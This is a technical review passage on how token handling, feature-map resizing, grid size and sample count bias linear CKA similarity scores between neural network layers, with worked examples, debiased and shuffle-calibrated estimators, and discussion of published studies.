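*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that matching relations within an image also does not directly constrain whether a patch gets consistent features across views, or whether pixel attributes can be recovered from those features. In its experiments with a DINO network as the reference, anchoring clearly improved correspondence between views in a medium-sized transformer and had mixed effects on the recovery of appearance. In a larger transformer, anchoring improved the recovery of appearance in deep layers but did not consistently improve correspondence.

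### Tokens without a place on the grid

Class tokens and register tokens do not represent patches, so they must be left out when positions are rows. *Beyond Statistical Priors* (2026), which puts a transformer's attention output back on the patch grid, numbers the class token 0 and the patches 1 to N. Code that keeps the first N vectors instead of the last N shifts every patch by one place, moving the last patch in each grid row to the start of the next, but CKA will still return a plausible number. DINOv3 has four register tokens as well as a class token, so a 256×256-pixel image produces 261 tokens, 256 of them patches.

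Leaving these tokens out can remove important information. Lappe and Giese's experiment suggests that, in the largest DINOv2 model, comparing only patches would miss much of what the last attention layer contributes to the final result. Some encoders avoid this problem. For example, Bulat and colleagues note that the SigLIP encoder in LLaVA-OneVision has no class token.

### Equal grids, unequal receptive fields

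A position's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence its vector. Resizing two maps to a shared grid matches the spacing between their positions but not their receptive fields.

In the network from Google's tutorial, each position in the 16 × 16 layer depends on 8 × 8 pixels, and each position in the next layer, which is 8 × 8, depends on 10 × 10 pixels. This mismatch is small, but other comparisons involve much larger ones. After ten 3 × 3 convolutions at full resolution, a position depends on 21 × 21 pixels, while a transformer token can depend on the whole image after one attention layer.

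Suppose one layer has a 16 × 16 grid and gives 1 at every position that an object covers and 0 elsewhere. A second layer computes the same map but averages each position over the 3 × 3 block centred on it. One-image CKA between the layers is 0.86 for an object that covers 8 × 8 positions, away from the border, and 0.11 for an object that covers a single position. Both layers put the object in the right place and differ only in how large an area each position draws on.

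Enlarging a coarse map does not undo such a difference. *From Tokens to Pixels* (2026), a study of images that record many wavelengths of light, explains that standard interpolation makes each new vector a weighted average of the original tokens. The weights don't depend on the image's content, so the boundaries between regions stay as coarse as the tokens.

The problem can be large, as with SigLIP and FastVLM, two encoders that Bulat and colleagues tested with LLaVA-OneVision. For a 384 × 384 pixel image, SigLIP produces 729 tokens and FastVLM 36, which would make grids of 27 × 27 and 6 × 6. Enlarging the smaller grid to match would produce 729 rows, all blends of the same 36 vectors. CKA would then pair each row with a SigLIP token for a patch about 14 pixels wide, although the original FastVLM tokens are spaced 64 pixels apart.

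The centres of the receptive fields also have to line up. Lenc and Vedaldi assigned each grid position to the centre of its receptive field when they studied how features move as an image rotates or changes size. Some resizing routines instead line up the corner positions of the two grids. When such a routine enlarges an 8 × 8 map to 16 × 16, the outermost positions are a quarter of a coarse cell away from where they should be.

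Training also affects what a position describes. As DINOv3 trained for longer, its patch tokens became less local and more similar to the class token, although the grid and architecture stayed the same. If BAGEL's version of SigLIP2 contains the three whole-image tokens that Heinrich and colleagues found, a few rows in the 16 × 16 comparison pair a summary of the whole image with the VAE's vector for one location. Bilinear resizing would also blend that summary into neighbouring rows.

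The localisation test that Yu and Park applied to VMamba and MambaOut can serve as a partial check when run on each network before the comparison. If one network's positions respond mainly to their own patch and the other's respond to large parts of the image, a low CKA score may reflect that difference, even if both networks treat the same regions as similar to one another.

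## How resizing a feature map changes the CKA score

Copying, averaging and bilinear interpolation all compute the value at each new position as a weighted sum of the values at old positions. Their effect on linear CKA can therefore be derived algebraically, and small examples show how large it can be.

### Images as rows

Let Xₛ again be the centred matrix of channel values at position s, with one row per image. Let W(r, s) be the weight that new position r gives to old position s, so that the new position holds Σₛ W(r, s) Xₛ. Every image gets the same weights, so centring can come before or after the resizing. Flattening the resized map and multiplying out the products gives the Gram matrix

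K = Σₛ Σₛ′ G(s, s′) Xₛ Xₛ′ᵀ, where G = WᵀW

Resizing affects the CKA score only through the table G, which has one entry for each pair of positions in the original feature map. Each of the two layers being compared has its own G, because one may need resizing when the other does not.

| Operation | Entries of G | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening without resizing | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | Each position meets only itself |
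| Copying every position k times | k on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | None: the score stays exactly the same |
| Bilinear enlarging | Positive for neighbours as well | Fine detail loses weight |
| Averaging blocks of k positions | 1/k² within a block, 0 between blocks | Detail inside the blocks disappears |
| Global average pooling of S positions | 1/S² everywhere | Only the mean of each map remains |

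Replacing every position in a feature map with k copies of itself doesn't change the CKA score, because it multiplies the whole Gram matrix by k, and this factor cancels. The score can shift a little if some positions get more copies than others. For example, enlarging a 6 × 6 grid to 27 × 27 by copying the nearest position makes four copies of some rows and columns and five of others, so a position gets 16, 20 or 25 copies.

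Bilinear enlarging adds no information either, but it changes the score. When it doubles the length of a row of positions, G has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.375 for direct neighbours, away from the ends of the row. A pattern that is constant along the row therefore gets a weight of 1.25 + 2 × 0.375 = 2. For a pattern that alternates between plus and minus, the neighbours count negatively, so the weight is 1.25 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5. Doubling both sides of a two-dimensional grid multiplies the factors, giving a constant pattern a weight of 4 and a checkerboard a weight of 0.25. Relative to the overall level, the finest detail keeps only one sixteenth of its original weight.

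Global pooling is the extreme case. Each entry of the flattened Gram matrix splits into a part that pooling keeps and a part that it discards:

Kᵢⱼ = S x̄ᵢ · x̄ⱼ + Σₛ (xᵢ(s) − x̄ᵢ) · (xⱼ(s) − x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ᵢ is the mean vector of image i. Pooling raises the score of two networks that agree on the means but not on the detail, and lowers it if they agree on the detail but not on the means. The similarity that remains after pooling can still be split by position in the image, because S x̄ᵢ · x̄ⱼ is the sum of xᵢ(s) · x̄ⱼ over all positions s. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) uses this kind of decomposition to draw heatmaps of how much each region of an image contributes to its similarity with another image.

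### Two pairs of networks that change places

Suppose four models each have a single channel and two positions, and respond to four images as follows:

| Image | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| C | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| D | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |

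Models 1 and 2 have the same image means, (1, −1, 0, 0). They differ only in that model 1 also separates images C and D by where the positive value lies. Models 3 and 4 share a strong contrast between the two positions, but their image means, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), are uncorrelated.

| Treatment of both maps | Models 1 and 2 | Models 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened, or enlarged by copying | 0.71 | 0.94 |
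| Enlarged to four positions by bilinear interpolation | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Averaged to one position | 1 | 0 |

When the first pair is flattened, Model 1's XᵀX has 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. Model 2's YᵀY has 2 in all four entries, so its norm is 4. XᵀY also has 2 in all four entries, which makes the numerator 16. The CKA score is therefore 16 / (5.66 × 4), or about 0.71.

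The choice of grid therefore determines which pair looks more alike. The flattened and pooled scores are both valid, but the flattened score measures similarity across everything the maps contain, while the pooled score measures only similarity in how strongly each channel responds overall. The bilinear score is harder to defend because it measures neither of these. Bilinear resizing is also unnecessary when images are the rows, because CKA can compare maps with different grid sizes directly.

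### How far a score can drift

Real feature maps have many positions, so averaging over them can remove a lot of variation that two networks don't share. For a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose as a simple model that each activation in a single-channel map is the sum of two values. The first depends on the image, is the same at all positions and in both networks, and has variance 1. The second has variance v and is independent across positions, images and networks.

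With many images, every covariance between a position in one network and a position in the other is 1, so the numerator of CKA is S². Within a network, each position has variance 1 + v and each pair of positions has covariance 1. The denominator is therefore S(1 + v)² + S(S − 1), and the score simplifies to

CKA = 1 / (1 + (2v + v²) / S)

Averaging blocks of k positions divides both v and S by k. If v is 16 on a 16 × 16 grid, block averaging gives these scores:

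| Grid after averaging | Variance of the unshared part | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 (original) | 16 | 0.47 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 4 × 4 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 1 × 1 (global pooling) | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Every row uses the same networks and images. Most of the change in score comes from the first two halvings of the grid, so a 4 × 4 map already scores much like a pooled one here. In trained networks, by contrast, unshared variation often spreads over several neighbouring positions, and small blocks then remove less of it. Two networks can also share the detail and differ in the means, as models 3 and 4 do, and then the scores would fall as the grid shrinks.

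The same reasoning applies to the stages that Kornblith and colleagues saw in the CKA heatmap of a residual network. At a stage boundary, the grid shrinks, the number of channels often grows, and the network applies new filters, all at once. Averaging the earlier stage's last map down to the later stage's grid and recomputing CKA would help separate these causes. If the score across the boundary rose sharply, much of the apparent difference would come from detail that the coarser grid cannot hold.

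*Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* computes CKA on the second-to-last stage of its radar image encoders. The final stage has a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels, and the paper argues that pooling it would destroy valuable spatial structure and that the unpooled map has "no natural scalar CKA summary". But flattening the map to 150,528 values per image does give a single score. The earlier stage also has a finer grid in this type of network, so pooling it to one vector merges more positions.

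### Positions as rows

When each row is a position, a researcher who compares a coarse map with a fine one must resize one of them. The obvious options are to average the fine map down or copy the coarse map's values up. Copying would not affect the score if each row were an image, but it does here because it adds rows and brings the fine map's detail into the comparison.

Let X be the coarse map and Y the fine one, both centred, with m fine positions inside each coarse position. Write Ȳ for the fine map after averaging over these blocks, and X↑ for the coarse map after copying each row m times. Three products are enough to work out the score:

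- X↑ᵀY = m XᵀȲ, because every copied row meets all the fine rows in its block, and only their sum counts.
- X↑ᵀX↑ = m XᵀX, because each row occurs m times.
- YᵀY = m ȲᵀȲ + D, where D collects the variation inside the blocks.

Putting them into the formula for CKA gives

CKA(X↑, Y) = CKA(X, Ȳ) × m‖ȲᵀȲ‖ / ‖YᵀY‖

Enlarging by copying therefore gives the score from averaging, multiplied by the between-block share of the fine map's covariance norm. This factor is at most 1 because m ȲᵀȲ and D are both covariance matrices, so their inner product can't be negative and adding D to m ȲᵀȲ can't reduce the norm. With a single channel, the factor is the share of the variance that lies between blocks.

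For example, let the coarse map be (1, −1) and the fine map be (3, −1, 1, −3). Averaging each half of the fine map gives (1, −1), which matches the coarse map, so the CKA score is 1. Copying each coarse value twice instead gives (1, 1, −1, −1). The fine map's sum of squares is 20, and its block means account for 4 of that, so the score is 4/20 = 0.2. Bilinear interpolation turns the coarse map into (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) and gives a score of 0.5.

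The perfect score tells us little in so small an example, because any two single-channel maps with two positions score 1 after centring unless one of them is constant. The factor of 0.2 is more informative. It depends only on the fine map, so no coarse map from any network can score above 0.2 against this fine map after copying. A researcher can compute this limit before looking at the second network, then use it to interpret the score. A score of 0.18 is close to the maximum if the limit is 0.2, but far below it if the limit is 0.9.

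Bilinear enlarging has no such simple formula, but it has a similar limit because it can't add detail that the coarse map lacks. It scored higher than copying in the example because the fine map happens to have its most extreme values at its two ends, as the interpolated map does.

Both methods are acceptable. Comparing the maps after averaging the fine one measures how well the two layers agree at the coarser resolution. Enlarging the coarse map instead also counts finer detail found in only one layer as disagreement. Averaging seems the better default for comparing how two networks process the same image regions, provided that the paper reports how much of the fine map's covariance the averaging removed.

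### A kidney study that averages onto a 32 × 32 grid

Hasko, Saluja and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Abnormal from Normal*, used this layout to study diseased glomeruli, the small filtering units of the kidney. They took a network trained to outline healthy kidney structures, ran it on 1,024 × 1,024-pixel microscope images, and recorded the feature maps at eleven stages. They kept the central 70% of each map's height and width, resampled this window to 32 × 32 by average pooling, and treated the resulting 1,024 positions as rows. They then computed linear CKA between every pair of stages, which gave one 11 × 11 table per glomerulus.

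The window is about 717 pixels wide, so each row covers a square of roughly 22 pixels. Detail inside such a square can't affect the score.

Hasko and colleagues averaged the tables for each disease category and subtracted the average for normal glomeruli from the same hospital. In global glomerulosclerosis, which scars the whole glomerulus, the largest difference was +0.187, between the second and fourth encoder layers. For a category of solidified glomeruli, it was +0.139, between two decoder stages. In segmental glomerulosclerosis, which scars only part of the glomerulus, no pair of stages differed from normal by more than 0.042. Two categories that a separate anomaly detector found equally easy to recognise had different CKA patterns, which suggests that CKA adds information.

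The copying result could also explain such differences. Average pooling onto a grid finer than a map's own can only repeat or blend the map's values, so any stage coarser than 32 × 32 would be compared as a roughly copied map. The finer stage's detail would then set a maximum for the CKA score between the two. If scarring makes tissue more uniform, the finer stage would have less detail in diseased glomeruli, which would raise that maximum and CKA with it, even if the two stages agreed no better at the coarse scale. Hasko and colleagues used a single grid size, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the analysis on the coarsest stage's own grid would distinguish them, because every finer map would be averaged down to that grid and this maximum would no longer apply.

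Their detector, which uses pooled vectors instead of CKA, shows that changing only the pooling region can affect performance. On the last decoder stage, its AUROC (the chance that it ranks a diseased glomerulus as more abnormal than a healthy one) was 0.866 with pooling over the whole map and 0.905 with pooling over the central 70% window. In the resizing formula, cropping sets the entries of G to zero for all positions outside the window.

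### Anti-aliasing and corner alignment

"Bilinear" doesn't fully specify a resizing method. Two settings in common software change the weights, and therefore the score.

Anti-aliasing matters when a map shrinks, because without it bilinear interpolation can ignore most of the old positions. Plain bilinear interpolation maps each new position to a point in the old grid and blends the old positions directly around that point, at most four of them. When each side shrinks by a factor of 2, those four are the whole 2 × 2 block, so the result equals block averaging. At a factor of 4, each new position covers 16 old ones but is computed from only the middle four. At a factor of 3, each new position falls exactly on an old one, so only one old position in nine is used. Shrinking a ResNet-50 map from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7, a factor of 8, uses four positions in every 64.

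Anti-aliasing widens the area averaged for each new position in proportion to the shrinkage. When each side of the map shrinks by a factor of 4, this area covers 8 × 8 old positions, with weights that fall off with distance. The result differs slightly from block averaging because the areas for neighbouring new positions overlap.

In the simple model of shared and unshared variation, the CKA score on the original 16 × 16 grid was 0.47. Averaging down to 4 × 4 divides the unshared variance by 16 and raises the score to 0.84. Bilinear shrinking without anti-aliasing uses only four positions per block, so it divides that variance by only 4, and the score is 0.40. Two researchers who both report "CKA on a 4 × 4 grid" could therefore get different scores, one above the original and one below it.

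Corner alignment matches the corner positions of the two grids instead of their outer edges, which shifts the sampling points. When a 64 × 64 map shrinks to 16 × 16, the points are 4.2 old positions apart instead of 4. The shift is zero at the middle of the map and grows to 1.5 old positions outward at the edges. If the other map is already 16 × 16, its outermost rows are paired with samples three eighths of a new cell too far out.

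The corner alignment setting also affects enlarging. In the example with the fine map (3, −1, 1, −3), corner alignment turns the coarse map into (1, 0.33, −0.33, −1) and raises the score from 0.5 to 0.64. With images as rows, it changes the bilinear score from 0.85 to 0.87 for models 1 and 2 and from 0.86 to 0.83 for models 3 and 4, so models 1 and 2 become the more similar pair.

In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, the general interpolation function leaves anti-aliasing and corner alignment off by default. Leaving corner alignment off is sound, but leaving anti-aliasing off is risky when shrinking a map by more than a factor of 2. Papers rarely mention either setting. Tan and colleagues, for instance, specify bilinear interpolation to 16 × 16 but neither setting, so another group could follow their description exactly and still get different CKA values.

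### Measurements at more than one size

Nobody seems to have systematically measured linear CKA across grid sizes. The closest work is *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data*, by Ljungqvist, Nordander and colleagues (2023). They trained copies of the object detector YOLOv3 on either real driving photographs or street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They then compared the copies layer by layer on 200 real photographs, flattening each feature map into one row per image.

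The detectors had trained on 416 × 416 images, but the flattened matrices at that size did not fit in memory, so the main comparison used images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. When the detector trained on real data and the one trained on synthetic data started from the same random seed, the CKA between them was above 0.9 in the first 13 layers, below 0.35 from layer 62 to layer 85, and between 0.05 and 0.2 in the layers that output the detections.

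Layers 62 to 85 have the coarsest grid in the network. With a 32-pixel image, that grid is a single position, so a 3 × 3 convolution there covers one real value and eight cells of padding. To check whether this explained the low scores in those layers, Ljungqvist and colleagues repeated the analysis with 64- and 128-pixel images, which give grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4. The heatmaps had a similar structure and the scores were again low, so the researchers concluded that the single-position grid might not be the cause.

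This is evidence that the broad pattern of a heatmap can survive a fourfold change in the grid's side length. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, since the paper gives average values only for the 32-pixel images. The check also changed more than the grid. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 reduced the average labelled object from 120 × 105 pixels in the original photographs to about 3 × 5 pixels. The networks' activations changed too. At 416 pixels, they varied slightly less in the detector trained on real data (standard deviation 0.96) than in the other two (0.98 to 1.00). At 32 pixels, they varied more in that detector (0.81 to 0.82) than in the others (0.72 to 0.74).

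Summing the Gram matrices one position at a time would have avoided the memory limit and allowed the comparison to run at 416 pixels, with the activations the detectors produce in normal use.

*Multi-scale Unified Network for Image Classification* (2024) also varies the input size, and uses linear CKA to examine how individual layers respond. This is useful for studying a network's robustness, but a difference in score then reflects both the network's response to a different image and the size of the feature map.

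*Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization* (2019) matched areas of the mouse visual cortex to layers of VGG16, a convolutional network. To test whether image resolution had determined the result, it repeated the matching with images of 32 × 32 and 128 × 128 pixels, half and double the original size. A measure that compares similarity matrices, as CKA does, placed the brain areas at nearly the same depth each time. SVCCA was more sensitive to resolution, but its matches stayed in the middle layers. The paper adds that resolution could still affect conclusions about which brain area lies deeper than another.

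Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations of one layer, also provide some evidence on pooling. *Size Matters* (2021) discusses experiments with VGG and ResNet models on inputs from 32 to 224 pixels, and concludes that global pooling affects the probes' results but not the overall pattern across layers. To limit the loss of information, it averages every map to a 4 × 4 grid instead of a single vector. However, a probe can learn to ignore unhelpful variation, whereas CKA weights every direction by its variance, so a grid that suits probes may not suit CKA.

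A further hint is that when Wald and colleagues compared flattened maps with matched positions, the two disagreed most in layers with the largest grids. All of this fits the algebra, which predicts the largest effects where maps have many positions and much fine detail. None of it measures how large the effects are in a typical trained network.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would compute the activations once, at the input size the networks were trained on, and then vary only the resizing. It could use several copies of one network trained from different random seeds, plus a second architecture with different grids. For each pair of layers, the test would block-average the maps to 16 × 16, 8 × 8, 4 × 4, 2 × 2 and 1 × 1, and compute CKA at each size, once with images as rows and once with positions as rows. It would then repeat this with bilinear shrinking, with and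 without anti-aliasing. For layers with unequal grids, it would also enlarge the coarse map to the size of the fine one.

Shrinking the grid reduces the number of features when images are rows, and the number of rows when positions are rows. Either change can alter the score that unrelated layers get by chance. When images are rows, an estimator such as the one Nguyen and colleagues used, which first sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, would remove much of this bias. Repeating every comparison with one network's images shuffled would give a baseline for each grid. When positions are rows, shuffling individual positions would disrupt the smoothness of the maps and set the baseline too low, so it would be better to pair each map with one from a different image.

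The most useful result would be the ranking of layer pairs at each size, more than the scores. Researchers could study this by repeating the 2019 layer-matching test on every grid. If the test's success rate and the ranking hardly changed between 16 × 16 and 4 × 4, researchers could choose a small grid for convenience and still compare their heatmaps with those of other groups. If pairs changed rank, as they do in the four-model example, a CKA value for a resized map would mean little without its grid size and resizing method.

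The experiment takes little compute because, with images as rows, block averaging needs no second pass through the network and each Gram matrix has only as many rows as there are images. Until someone runs it, a researcher can run a small version by recomputing the main comparison on one finer and one coarser grid and reporting all three scores.

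## How much of a high score is due to the number of features and samples

Two unrelated layers can get a linear CKA close to 1 if they have many more features than samples. Changing the grid size changes either the number of features or the number of samples, so part of any difference in CKA between grids may not come from what the layers represent.

### Why unrelated layers look alike

Suppose a layer has 10,000 features with independent random values, recorded for 100 images. The images' activation vectors then have nearly the same length and are almost perpendicular to each other. The Gram matrix has values near 10,000 on the diagonal and around 100, positive or negative, everywhere else. A second layer of this kind produces almost the same matrix, so the CKA between the two is about 0.99.

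The score reflects a real similarity, since both layers place all the images at roughly equal distances from one another. But shuffling the images in one layer would leave the score just as high, so it carries no information about how the layers treat particular images.

A short calculation gives the chance level for any number of features. Let X have n rows and p columns of independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be an unrelated matrix with n rows and q columns. Leaving aside the small effect of centring:

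- Each of the pq entries of XᵀY is a sum of n products of unrelated values, and its square averages n. Therefore ‖XᵀY‖² is about npq.
- XᵀX has p diagonal entries close to n and about p² other entries whose squares average n. Therefore ‖XᵀX‖² is about n²p + np², or np(n + p).
- In the same way, ‖YᵀY‖² is about nq(n + q).

Putting these into the formula for CKA gives

chance level ≈ √(pq / ((n + p)(n + q)))

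which is p/(n + p) when p = q. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a nearly identical formula, with n + 1 in place of n, which they take from a 2008 paper by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient.

For feature maps, the effect of grid size depends on the layout:

| Layout | Grid | Samples | Features | Chance level |
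|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images as rows, 256 channels | 1 × 1 (global pooling) | 1,000 | 256 | 0.20 |
| | 7 × 7, flattened | 1,000 | 12,544 | 0.93 |
| | 56 × 56, flattened | 1,000 | 802,816 | 0.999 |
| Positions of one image as rows, 3,584 channels | 8 × 8 | 64 | 3,584 | 0.98 |
| | 16 × 16 | 256 | 3,584 | 0.93 |
| | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 3,584 | 0.78 |

When spatial positions are flattened into the feature dimension, a finer grid adds features, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. When each position is treated as a separate sample, a finer grid lowers that score because it adds samples.

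The formula is a product of one factor per layer, √(p/(n + p)), so a heatmap of unrelated layers can show a pattern. With 1,000 images, two flattened 56 × 56 maps would score 0.999, while a flattened 7 × 7 map and a pooled one would score 0.43. The layers with the largest grids would form a bright square only because of their size.

### Correlated features lower the chance level

The features of a real network are correlated, so these numbers are only illustrations. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, a review of ways to measure association between data tables, give an exact result that allows for correlation. Averaged over every possible shuffling of the rows of Y, the RV coefficient, and therefore linear CKA, is

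√(β_X β_Y) / (n − 1), where β = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is again the variance along principal component i. The quantity β, also called the participation ratio, is an effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p if p directions share it equally. For independent Gaussian features, β is about np/(n + p), which gives the approximate formula again.

The layer in the earlier example, with one component of variance 100 and a hundred components of variance 1, has a β of 200²/10,100, or about 4. Two unrelated layers of this kind would therefore have an average CKA of about 0.004 with 1,000 images. If all 101 components had equal variance, the average would be about 0.1. Neighbouring positions in a feature map tend to vary together, so a flattened map can have a β far below its number of columns.

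Since β equals the squared trace of the centred Gram matrix divided by its squared norm, a researcher can compute the average chance level from matrices that CKA needs anyway. Measuring how far individual scores spread around this average still requires shuffling.

The chance level can also hide the effect of resizing. In the simple model of the previous section, two networks share one value per image, and each position adds unshared variation that block averaging reduces. Those scores assumed many images. With only 200 images, the same calculation gives:

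| Grid after averaging | CKA with many images | CKA with 200 images | Chance level with 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.005 |

Averaging the feature maps from 16 × 16 to 1 × 1 raises the true similarity by 0.42, but the measured rise with 200 images is only 0.21. Comparisons across grid sizes therefore need either many images or a correction.

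### The debiased estimator

In the random example, the diagonals of the Gram matrices cause all of the inflation in the numerator. A diagonal entry is the inner product of a sample with itself, which is positive in every layer, so the products of corresponding diagonal entries add up to about npq even when the layers are unrelated. The products of off-diagonal entries average zero.

The remedy is to leave out the comparisons of a sample with itself. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. An estimator by Song and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues use, is

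HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The last two terms in the square brackets do the work of centring, which ordinary centring could not do here without bringing the diagonal back in. The estimator needs at least four samples. Debiased CKA uses it in place of HSIC throughout:

debiased CKA = HSIC₁(K, L) / √(HSIC₁(K, K) · HSIC₁(L, L))

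The result can range from −1 to 1, and a small negative value means that the two layers are slightly less similar than unrelated layers are on average.

The same estimator can also be written as an inner product of two "U-centred" matrices, which have zero diagonals and rows that sum to zero. *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) proves that this inner product averages exactly zero over all shufflings of the samples, and gives its exact variance. Dividing by the norms, which shuffling does not change, gives debiased CKA a standard deviation of

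√(2 / (n(n − 3)))

This is 0.0014 for 1,000 samples, 0.006 for 256 and 0.023 for 64, regardless of what the layers contain. A debiased score of 0.05 from 1,000 images is therefore small but much larger than random pairing produces. The paper adds that the mean and variance do not determine how often extreme values occur, so a precise significance test still needs the shuffled scores.

Josse and Holmes describe an older correction, the modified RV coefficient, which deletes the diagonals after centring. Smilde and colleagues tested it in a simulation that gradually increased the correlation between two data tables. The ordinary coefficient rose only from 0.85 to 0.99, while the modified one rose from 0 to 1. A later paper showed that the modified version is still somewhat biased.

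### Computing it in batches

Debiasing also makes it possible to process images in small batches. Nguyen and colleagues average each of the three HSIC₁ values over k batches and only then take the ratio:

minibatch CKA = mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · mean HSIC₁(Lᵢ, Lᵢ))

Here Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the Gram matrices for batch i. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the value for the whole dataset treated as one batch. In their experiments, they went through the test set ten times, sampling without replacement within each pass.

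With the ordinary estimator, the batch size would replace n in the chance level. Two unrelated flattened 7 × 7 maps with 256 independent channels would score 0.98 in batches of 256 images, but 0.56 in a single batch of 10,000. HSIC₁ avoids this problem, which fits the earlier observation that batch size barely affected the heatmaps of Raghu and colleagues.

### Random data, brain recordings and added noise

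Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on random matrices, comparing a fixed 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns, while debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient correctly showed no similarity. The formula predicts that ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. It would approach 1 only if both matrices had many more columns than rows, because each matrix contributes its own factor to the formula.

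They then compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings from people looking at the same photographs. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow (720 images), and MEG, which picks up magnetic fields outside the head (1,854 images). They repeated each comparison with the images shuffled, and again with random numbers in place of the recordings.

Ordinary CKA was high even for random numbers. For the brain recordings, it rose from layer to layer, but it rose in the same way when the images were shuffled. Shuffling did not change the MEG scores and lowered the fMRI scores only slightly. Debiased CKA was zero for random and shuffled data, slightly positive for fMRI, and close to zero for MEG. Someone who saw only the ordinary scores could have concluded that both networks process images much as the brain does.

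Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA has one component that depends on the general structure of neural data and another that depends on the particular images. Given Josse and Holmes's result, the first component can be understood as the chance level, which depends on β. Shuffling doesn't change β, so shuffled recordings keep the chance level produced by their own correlations, while a matrix of random numbers with the same dimensions has a different one.

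Noise can even raise ordinary CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used CKA to compare a language model's vectors for 1,024 image captions with DINOv2's vectors for the images. Ordinary CKA went up when they added random noise to the caption vectors or shuffled which caption belonged to which image. Noise lowered debiased CKA for correct pairs and had no systematic effect on it for shuffled ones.

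Noise with many dimensions adds about the same amount to every diagonal entry of a layer's Gram matrix and little elsewhere. As the noise grows, the centred Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the centring matrix H, and the layer's CKA with another layer approaches √(β_Y / (n − 1)), where β_Y is the other layer's effective dimension and n is the number of samples. With an effective dimension of 40 and 1,024 samples, this limit is 0.20, so enough noise would raise any score that was lower without it. Dropout or heavy quantisation could have the same effect on a comparison between feature maps.

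Debiasing removes only the part of the score that would remain after shuffling. It does not remove similarity that comes from the architecture or the images. For example, the untrained radar encoder described earlier resembled the trained one even under debiased CKA. An untrained network is therefore a necessary second baseline for questions about learning.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It shuffles the samples of one layer many times (200 in their experiments) and recomputes the score each time. The threshold τ is the value that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them. The calibrated score is

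max((score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

so everything up to the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. Suppose a flattened comparison scores 0.95 with a threshold of 0.93, and a pooled comparison scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.38, so the pooled pair is now ahead.

In the simple model with 200 images, using the average chance level of 0.40 as the threshold brings the inflated score of 0.68 back to 0.47. This works because the two layers in that model have the same spread of variances, but it may not be exact in general. Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated scores closely matched the analytical correction for CKA on their test data.

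Their method also corrects a bias that debiasing does not. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs, so the highest score rises with depth even between random layers. To correct for this, the method repeatedly applies the same shuffling to all layers of one model, takes the highest score each time, and compares the original highest score with these. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest score does not remove the inflation.

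Gröger and colleagues applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that as neural networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, with between 0.19 and 8 features per sample. At 8 features per sample, independent features alone would produce a CKA of 0.89.

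Before calibration, linear CKA between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A measure of shared nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. Its chance level with ten neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, and does not depend on the number of features. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the overall geometry that CKA measures.

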